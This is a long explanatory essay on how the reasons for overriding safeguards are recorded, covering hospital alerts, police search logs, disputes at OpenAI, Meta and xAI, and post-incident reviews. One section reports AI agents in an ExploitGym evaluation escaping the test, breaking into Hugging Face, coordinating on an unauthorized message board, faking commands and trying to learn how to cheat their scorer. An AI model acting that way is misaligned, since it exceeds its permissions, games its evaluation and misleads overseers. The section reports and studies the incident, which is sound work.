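In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, analysed records of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies, covering about ten months. Many of the reasons were as vague as "investigation", but others were specific enough for EFF to identify hundreds of searches connected with political protests. Earlier that year, the news site 404 Media had reported on more than 4,000 searches in which local and state police appeared to be helping federal immigration enforcement. Flock had no formal contract with federal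 immigration authorities at the time. Reporters could find these searches because officers had typed words like "immigration" into the reason field.

The best-known entry was written by an officer at a Texas sheriff's office, who searched cameras across the country and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". When 404 Media published it, the office said that the woman's family had feared for her safety. Documents that EFF obtained months later showed that the office had opened a death investigation over the fetus. The reason typed at the time was more accurate than the office's later explanation, and without it nobody would have asked for the documents.

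The reason field caught people who didn't expect anyone to read what they typed. This benefit is probably temporary, because an officer who has followed the coverage knows what not to type. It also depended on outsiders obtaining and searching the logs, although the agencies responsible for checking the reasons already had access to them in Flock's records.

### Working out the reason from other records

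If people won't write reasons, software can try to work them out. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, then at the University of Michigan, proposed this for hospital records in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They started with an access log showing who had opened which patient's record, and observed that the reason for most accesses is already elsewhere in the hospital's database.

Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's record. The software looks for a chain of entries that leads from Alice back to Dave:

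```
access log      user = Dave     patient = Alice
appointments    patient = Alice doctor  = Dave
explanation     "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave"
```

The general pattern, which applies to any doctor and patient, is called an explanation template. An algorithm finds these templates by searching for chains that account for many log entries. Appointments don't explain why a nurse on Dave's team opened the record, so the method also identifies groups of staff who often work on the same patients, and treats a colleague's appointment as an explanation. The method could explain over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan's hospitals.

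The explanations are plausible, but they are not always the real reasons. If Dave is Alice's doctor and also her inquisitive neighbour, and he opens her record to find out about her divorce, the appointment still explains the access. Unexplained accesses aren't necessarily improper either, since an honest one will go unexplained if the relevant appointment was never entered. The method is good at reducing the number of accesses to check, and would leave a privacy officer with fewer than 60,000 out of a million.

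Slight and colleagues did something similar by hand. In 80 of their cases, the doctor had chosen "other" and typed nothing, but in 70 of those the patient's notes contained a possible reason. Predicting dismissals is a related but weaker approach. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a Vanderbilt University Medical Center model that used patients' characteristics to predict which alerts staff would dismiss. Such predictions can help a hospital decide which alerts to fix, but they don't explain why Dave dismissed an alert for Alice, even if doctors usually dismiss it for patients like her.

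The manager's decision to switch off the misuse filter would be hard to explain with Fabbri and LeFevre's approach. A hospital's appointment bookings show what an access was for, but there is no similar record of the reason for the product lead's call.

### Somebody has to read the answers

Doctors sometimes give useful reasons when they override alerts. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, was reading doctors' free-text override comments and happened to notice a problem. The comments led to the discovery of five malfunctioning alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*.

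Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then reviewed the comments systematically. Doctors had been using them to report broken alerts for years, but nobody was reading them. The team found malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules, far more than they had expected, and they regard that as a minimum. For hospitals without the staff to read every comment, they suggest searching for words that irritated people use.

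Grudin's rule about who does the work and who gets the value probably explains much of the difference between these comments and entries like "CCCC". A doctor who is sick of a faulty warning wants it fixed, but she gets nothing from justifying a duplicate-tablet override for the fortieth time that day. Wright and colleagues recommend that the team maintaining the alerts read such feedback and reply promptly, which gives people a reason to keep writing. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review aimed at hospital managers, advises them to monitor the reasons for overrides as well as their rate, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision as easily as fatigue.

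A reason field is most likely to collect useful answers when the prompt is rare, the options are specific to the decision, and someone reads the answers soon enough to act on them. No experiment has tested these conditions together, and they are easier to meet for some decisions than for others. A ward doctor facing 323 alerts per 100 orders will keep clicking whatever is quickest, much as Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands after fifty prompts. But switching off a misuse filter ought to be rare enough for a manager to stop and write a sentence.

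Wright and colleagues make two more suggestions that would suit her case. They want doctors to be able to order the blood test from the alert itself, so that "will monitor" leads to a test. The equivalent for the filter is a box for entering when it should come back on, connected to a timer that restores it. They also want doctors who defer to someone else to name that person, who must accept responsibility before the order goes ahead. Under that rule, a manager who gave "the vice-president wants it" as her reason would have to wait for the vice-president to confirm it.

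## What records survived when AI companies' safeguards were bypassed or overruled?

In 2023, OpenAI had a new model nearly ready for release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had decided the model did not need a safety review, and Murati checked with the lawyers.

She was doing by hand what the hospital researchers wanted software to enforce, which was getting confirmation from the person whose authority a decision rests on. The surviving records of the episode are a chat message and her later testimony. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also had disputes over safeguards that were rejected or bypassed. In those cases too, outsiders have learned very little from the companies' approval systems.

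### OpenAI: what the lawyers had supposedly decided

The safeguard was OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluates models before release. (The company also has a board of directors, which is a different body.)

Murati described the episode under oath in a video deposition recorded before the trial. Jurors in Oakland, California, watched it on 6 May 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company for abandoning their charitable purpose. A lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's decision, and she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that she had gone to Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account differed from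 Altman's. She then sent the model to the safety board.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of the model then behind ChatGPT, though reports of the deposition generally called it only a new AI model. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, identified it in memos to fellow directors in the autumn of 2023.

The day after the jury saw Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different account of the same model in court. He said Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site. If Murati is right, there was a review, because she insisted on one. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept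 such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view, but Schizer was taking Molo's facts as given, so his testimony doesn't help to establish them. A dated entry in the safety board's files would show which version is right.

The best record of the reasoning is in Sutskever's memos. Murati had put her question to Kwon over Slack, a workplace chat service, and he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This is a contemporaneous record in the full sense. Kwon wrote it before the directors dismissed Altman that November and before Musk sued. It matters because Murati now runs a rival AI company, and without the message it would be easier to put her testimony down to rivalry. (She doesn't seem to have been out to remove Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him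 to stay as chief executive, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him.)

Still, the message gives only Kwon's side. It suggests that Murati told him at the time what Altman had said, and that Kwon didn't recognise it. It doesn't show why Altman said it. He could have invented the legal advice, misunderstood a conversation with another lawyer, or assumed that an update to an approved model needed no new approval. Murati could testify that his statement was untrue, but she had no direct knowledge of what he believed when he made it.

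Altman's reported answers in court were about his honesty in general. Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* transcribed an exchange in which he said he was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not told the truth, but denied telling lies to advance his business interests. In these answers, he did not explain where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal", and the company argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

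Altman testified on 12 May, with closing arguments due on 14 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so a verdict for either side would not settle what Altman told Murati, or why.

### How the Slack message got out

Kwon's message was stored on OpenAI's own systems, and the people with the most interest in it ran the company. Sutskever collected about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the other directors. Some pages were photographs that he or his helpers took with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He sent the finished memos as disappearing messages because he feared what would happen if Altman found out.

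A director of the company, with a legal duty to oversee it, collected evidence about its chief executive by photographing screens, then tried to make sure the collection would delete itself. Somebody kept a copy, and journalists have since read it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, regrets that the public can't read it too. Outsiders have to rely on extracts that journalists chose from material Sutskever had selected to make a case against Altman. Kwon's reply is clear enough on its own, but what he and Murati wrote before and after it might matter.

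The directors gave very little explanation when they dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, and the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that even senior colleagues didn't know what the directors had relied on.

### A test in India

OpenAI's other known lapse involved a release that should have waited for the safety board's evaluation. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it.

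The directors found out by chance. In December 2022, Altman briefed them for many hours without mentioning India. As Tasha McCauley, a director, was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". This account comes from the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. In the article, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalls that the missed review "was kind of completely ignored".

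OpenAI's directors had no particular reason to look for a missed review, and learned of it only because an employee who knew about it told them in person. According to TechCrunch, the episode was one of the red flags that led them to dismiss Altman the following year. The published accounts don't show who at Microsoft decided to go ahead without the review, or whether anyone at OpenAI agreed beforehand. No record of anyone persuading anyone else not to wait has been made public.

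An ordinary record of approvals did help answer a different question at the same meeting. Altman told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes how Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documentation and learned that the committee had approved only one. One of the two unapproved additions let customers adapt the model for specific tasks.

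Toner didn't need anyone's reasons to find this out, because a list of what a committee approved is enough to test a claim that it approved something. A decision that the committee's approval isn't needed is harder to check, because it may never reach the committee's files. Altman's reported statement about GPT-4 Turbo concerned such a decision, and checking it required asking Kwon.

### Meta: "Mark decision"

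The most detailed set of internal messages comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In early 2024 it released AI companions, chatbots that users can talk to as they would to a friend or romantic partner. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing Meta over children's safety, and obtained staff emails and chats through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax describes the state's filing, which became public in January 2026.

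Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to the plans in writing. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

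Staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. In March 2024 one employee told another that they had pushed hard for such controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision", a reference to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The filing cites no message or memo from Zuckerberg.

His supposed decision therefore reached the public in four steps:

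1. Zuckerberg rejected the parental controls, or said something that others took for a rejection.
2. Leaders in the generative AI group told the safety staff that it was his decision.
3. One employee repeated this to a colleague in a chat message.
4. Meta handed over the message in discovery, and the state quoted from it.

The message is direct evidence of the third step and good evidence of the second. The employee was writing to a colleague soon after the events and had no obvious reason to make up the explanation. The message is also fairly strong evidence that staff asked for the controls and were turned down.

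The message is weaker evidence of the first step. Someone could write "Mark decision" to end an argument even if Mark had not decided. If he had, the message doesn't show what his staff had asked him. He might have rejected parental controls altogether, one expensive version of them, or a proposal to delay the launch until they were ready. The message also doesn't show whether anyone told him about the safety team's objections or, if they did, why he disagreed.

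People who objected to decisions at OpenAI and Meta said that someone had defended those decisions by citing an absent authority. Murati could message OpenAI's general counsel on Slack and get an answer, but an employee on Meta's safety staff would have found it much harder to ask Zuckerberg whether he had really said what was attributed to him, and none of the quoted messages shows anyone trying.

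The closest thing to a recorded reason is a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", that adults should be able to have racier conversations about sex, and that the "narrative should be framed around ... general principles of choice and non-censorship". Those principles may have been his reason for the policy, but the word "narrative" suggests that they may instead have been a way to present it to others. The omitted words make it harder to tell. The summary, as quoted, also concerns what adults could discuss and includes no reason for refusing parental controls.

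### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". His objection deserves some weight, because the state chose what to quote and was trying to win. A single message in which Zuckerberg asked for a better version of the controls would change the account, and the state might not have included it in its filing.

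Meta has its own files and could show better than anyone what the state's selection of documents leaves out, if it is prepared to publish more. Stone's rebuttal instead drew on the selected documents. He said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create romantic companions under 18. A message from February 2024 gives this some support. In it, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Zuckerberg held roughly those views, though only "at least younger teens" were to be kept from explicit conversations.

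But that message is also second-hand. If a colleague's report is good enough to show that Zuckerberg wanted the restrictions, Meta can't reasonably dismiss "Mark decision" just because a colleague reported it. Both reports could be accurate, since Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers and also rejected a switch for parents.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that a formal Meta document, its guidelines for chatbots, called it acceptable to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta replied that the document allowing this had been in error and that it was changing its policies. This after-the-fact explanation leaves unclear how such an error got into official guidelines and who approved it.

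Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones reported for Reuters in August 2026 that, in New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found the company's platforms to be a public nuisance and ordered safeguards for its chatbots, including a ban on romantic or sexualised conversations with children in the state. A jury had earlier ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. Meta said it would appeal against the judge's ruling. The judge could assess how the platforms affected children without deciding who had rejected the parental controls two years before, so his ruling adds little to what the messages show about Zuckerberg.

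There is no reason to expect an access log to fill the gap, because the safety staff were asking for a control that did not yet exist, and refusing their request changed no settings. Their objections survive because they had to write to somebody to make them, while the person who refused could do so in a meeting without writing anything down.

### xAI: a change at 3:15 in the morning

TechCrunch reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI took a better approach to safety than xAI. xAI had a public failure of its own in May 2025, when Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, to its answers to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers.

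The cause was a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user types. VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement, which said that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" at approximately 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement said that the change violated xAI's policies and that its code review process, in which staff examine a change before it takes effect, "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the same wording and adds that the company had reversed the change.

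The statement gives the type of event, the time, the place and the outcome. The time is slightly uncertain because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, which California doesn't use in May. Read literally, it would be 4:15 a.m. there. The statement doesn't identify who made the change, although a working access log would normally contain the account. The public therefore knows neither who made the change nor why, whereas in the earlier cases it can name the people involved but can't establish their reasons.

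"Circumvented" could mean, for example, that an engineer had permission to edit the live prompt directly or used a shortcut meant for emergencies. Even if the change was unauthorised, someone senior could have asked for it, since a senior person can ask for something that company policy forbids. Musk had promoted claims about white genocide, and some people suspected an instruction from above. VentureBeat left open whether the change was a political stunt, one employee's protest or a failed experiment. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, so it may well know why the change was made, but it published the time of the change and not the motive.

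Grok also generated an explanation that blamed a "rogue employee", but this isn't evidence, because a chatbot produces plausible text whether or not it has access to the company's change records. People on X were also already discussing xAI's statement by then.

This was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, users found that xAI had changed Grok's prompt to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company attributed the change to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. xAI did describe the person that time, but the employee's previous job doesn't explain why the change was made or show whether anyone else agreed to it.

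### What publishing the prompts adds

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share and track code. The last promise matters most here, because it gives outsiders a record that they can check without suing anybody.

GitHub stores each change as a *commit*, which contains the old and new wording, a date, an author and a short message. This one is invented:

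```
commit    8e41c07
author    sync-bot
date      2026-03-12 18:42:16
message   Update prompt
-  Refuse requests for help with harmful acts.
+  Answer all requests from test accounts.
```

The last two lines improve on an access log, which might show only that the prompt changed, because anyone can read both the old instruction and the new one. If xAI publishes every change promptly, the public could see a sentence about South Africa within minutes, and whoever added it would know that in advance.

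The commit message is another place to give a reason, but "Update prompt" is about as informative as "Physician Approved Override". The listed author may be a program that copies files from the company's private systems, as in the example, in which case the commit would not show who wrote or approved the change. xAI could require a signed explanation with every commit, but it did not promise to.

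Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using. Someone who can bypass code review may also be able to change the live prompt without updating the public copy, and the GitHub history would then show no change. To detect this, outsiders would have to compare Grok's behaviour with the published text. Odd behaviour is also what revealed the change in May, before xAI had published any prompts.

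A company can also steer a chatbot without changing its prompt. The Decoder points to April 2025 tests in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. It suggests that xAI may have used other means, such as further training. The tests don't prove this, because a chatbot's answers vary and companies update models for many reasons. When someone asked for openness about these other controls too, Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, answered "Good point".

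So publication makes one kind of bypass harder to hide. If the same thing happened again, the public would have a better chance of seeing the exact words somebody added, though publication probably wouldn't help them learn who wanted those words there.

### Who held the reasoning

| Episode | Reasoning on record from the time | Who held it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | Kwon's Slack reply, which contradicts the reason Altman gave | OpenAI, with copies in Sutskever's memos | The memos reached journalists, and Murati testified |
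| OpenAI, test in India | None public | Unknown | An employee told a director |
| Meta, parental controls | Colleagues' reports of what Zuckerberg wanted, without his reason for refusing the controls | Meta | New Mexico's lawsuit |
| xAI, Grok's prompt | None public | xAI, if it exists | xAI admitted the change after users noticed it |

None of the four episodes has a public document in which the person who set the safeguard aside explains why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo episode comes closest to having a record of the reasoning made at the time, but that record consists of a lawyer failing to recognise the reason.

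The Slack reply and the Meta messages come from ordinary workplace chat. If Meta had followed the invented company's 30-day limit for chat, its March 2024 message would have disappeared by the end of April, about 21 months before the state's filing became public. The companies held almost all of the records, and the messages came out only because a director was frightened enough to photograph them or a state had the legal power to demand them. xAI's records may be just as revealing, but outsiders have seen only its statement.

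Even when a company keeps a formal record of a decision, people may dispute it. Holden Karnofsky, then a director of OpenAI, objected to the structure that first let the company take investors' money in return for capped profits. He was recorded as voting against it in notes from the time, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes, but as abstaining in the official minutes. The article reports that the minutes recorded an abstention after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI replies that several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the minutes to support them. The vote concerned the company's structure, not a model's safety, but a safety committee's minutes could go wrong in the same way. An investigator who had only the minutes would see an abstention and have little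 reason to ask Karnofsky about it.

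## What can a review reconstruct after an incident?

A post-incident review investigates how a harmful or unauthorised event came about, usually by drawing on logs, messages and interviews. An investigator who doubts the minutes of a meeting, for example, can read what people wrote to each other that week or ask them what happened. If the invented company reviewed the evening when its misuse filter went off, it would learn something different from each source.

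| Evidence | What it gives the reviewer | When it dates from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | The order of events and the accounts involved | The moment of the act | Nobody kept it, or somebody altered it |
| Messages | The arguments that people put in writing | Usually before the decision | People argued by phone, or wrote with a later reader in mind |
| Interviews | Reasons as people remember them, including what they said aloud | Days to years afterwards | People forget, protect themselves and know how it ended |

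Of the three sources, only interviews could give the reviewer evidence of the phone call. If she questioned the manager and the product lead separately, and both remembered a promise to have the filter back on by eight, she could be fairly confident that one of them had made it.

The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the call changed the manager's mind. The manager might have approved the request anyway, and no log, message or interview can show what would have happened without the call.

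### Agents that wrote down their reasons

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

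Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the longer document, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working through a problem. The investigators could therefore read the reasoning that came just before many of the agents' actions.

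They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also learned a good deal about why. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and came to think that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

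An investigator with only the access logs would have seen a break-in at a company that stores datasets, and would probably have concluded that the agents were after the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Their interest in it rested on a false belief about the kind of scorer OpenAI was using, and the logs would not have revealed that belief.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the board's research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. There is no similar record of the objection to the filter test that a colleague raised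 over lunch.

No reviewer gets this much from people, but the record was still incomplete. The transcripts gave times only for an agent's start and finish, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were obvious small tests, but they can't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

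In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store, where they had also been leaving each other messages. Replacing the store was a sensible repair, but by OpenAI's own account it erased the messages, which were evidence of what the agents had been telling each other in June.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable. They spot-checked what they could but say they had to defer to it a good deal.

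### Who approved the test?

A review can learn much less about the people who set up the test. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to catch hacking, were intentionally off for the evaluations. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". Neither statement explains who made this decision, who agreed to it, or why.

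One likely reason for leaving out a filter that stops a model from hacking is that it would spoil a test of how well the model can hack. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. In principle, a detector can raise an alarm without blocking anything. Somebody may have considered this option for the test and rejected it, or nobody may have thought of it.

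The decision most like the manager's click came a few days before the break-in. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations while it dealt with the problem. Then, on 7 July, in Wijk and colleagues' words, "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments." That sentence includes the date and the company's name, but not who gave the approval, what they knew about the agents' behaviour in June, whether anyone objected, or what conditions they set.

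The investigators had agreed to a narrow brief. Their seven questions covered the models, the instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed. None covered who approved the set-up. The effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but about the agents' behaviour and how the datasets had been put together. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain a lot, but this was also out of scope.

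OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they flag. One flagged redaction covers some context about how the main model was trained and used.

An earlier METR post listed questions for a fuller investigation, including, according to The Decoder, which safeguards were active. The answer could show that a filter was off, but investigators would still need to find out why.

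OpenAI was free to question its own staff, and it admits to human failures in its report. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the agents' behaviour back to May. It concluded that it had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs before the break-in, in the words of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Failing to act on a warning, unlike missing one, means that somebody saw it and carried on, perhaps for a reason. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) think the report also leaves open which controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

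One commenter on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI invited them back twice, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and gave them data they asked for. Both views seem fair to me, because the investigation was unusually open about the agents but didn't examine the people involved.

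### Thirty thousand documents and a short summary

WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal was entirely about the people involved. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the directors who had dismissed him.

The summary attributes Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, and says that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances were not the cause. It also says that the directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

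These are findings about people's reasons, and outsiders can't see the evidence for them. TechCrunch, for example, described the missed safety review in India as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. That is consistent with the summary if the directors objected more to not being told about the release than to the release itself. WilmerHale may have asked them whether this was so. The summary doesn't mention India or GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati's account of what the lawyers had supposedly decided became public through Musk's lawsuit instead.

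According to the New Yorker's April 2026 article, the firm produced no written report. If so, the review has the same defect as the approval at 18:42, because neither decision has a recorded rationale.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, defended it in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that it had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. There are also practical reasons not to put such a review in writing. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before the summary came out, and his lawyers would have wanted a frank report. Witnesses may also say more to a lawyer if they don't expect their words to be published.

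Those are good reasons not to publish the interviews, but weaker reasons to have no written findings at all, even for the company's future directors, who will have to judge the same chief executive. A firm can write a confidential report and a fuller public summary.

In 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, reported that officials had authorised AI chat tools for clinicians without coordinating with the department's own patient safety centre. The inspector general's staff learned from interviews that this happened because the department ran its work on AI in health care through an informal collaboration between officials, with no formal mechanism for tracking the risks. An informal arrangement produces few documents, so a reviewer who read only the files might have found the authorisation without learning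 how the safety centre had been left out. However, the people who described the arrangement were also accountable for it, so they may have had reason to present it favourably.

### Cancelled at 7:06, reported at 7:17

On 20 October 2025 police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps. The school system uses software called Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns and alerts staff when it detects one. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

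- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer. It is after hours, so he calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrives.

The cancellation was an output override and, judging by the evidence, a correct one. Three people reviewed what the AI system had flagged and dismissed it within two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal acted on the alert anyway. The timeline doesn't show whether she had seen the cancellation and disagreed with it or didn't know about it.

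Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to the report, as quoted by the Baltimore Banner, the principal told investigators that she had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She said she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds. The investigators found this possible because someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation text. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports their finding that she had not seen the cancellation.

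The inspector general recovered a reason for the call, which the timeline lacked, but it depends mostly on the principal's word. Investigators could check it against her phone's call history, which would show whether she tried to reach the safety staff before 7:17, and a read receipt, if the messaging system kept one, which would show when she opened the cancellation. Neither the Banner nor WMAR reports that investigators obtained these records.

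The inspector general was stricter about another claim. Investigators were told that principals had received in-person Omnilert training before the system went live, but nobody provided attendance logs, a simple record that would have settled the matter. The inspector general therefore treated the claim as unverified.

Even what the software reacted to is in dispute. A company spokesperson said the lighting made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general's report says the software reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag.

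The report found no bias in the software, which it says does not take race into account. But the student's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. Nothing reported from the investigation answers that question. Interviewing the principal probably wouldn't answer it either, just as a judge's stated reasons wouldn't reveal a bias she didn't know she had. Hundreds of decisions might show a pattern, but here there is only one to examine.

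In November 2026 four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. Their complaint alleges that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, according to *Students Sue Baltimore County Schools, Police, and AI Vendor* (2026), an article on the small local site Focal News. "Overrode" implies that she knew about the cancellation, but she told the inspector general that she didn't. The students' lawyer asked whether she had the authority to override it. This is still only an allegation, and the school system and police declined to comment. If the case goes ahead, the students can ask for the phone records.

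The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) explains that the office may subpoena witnesses, take sworn testimony and compel the production of records. It also describes an investigation into how the Somerset County school board hired new lawyers. The board refused to cooperate, and its documents were too sparse to give a clear timeline. The inspector general still found that the board had broken state law, but could not determine how it had weighed its options.

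### Reasons that people make up honestly

Psychologists have spent fifty years studying how reliable a witness's explanation is when she cooperates and tells the truth as she sees it.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic paper that is pessimistic about people's ability to report the reasons for their choices. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

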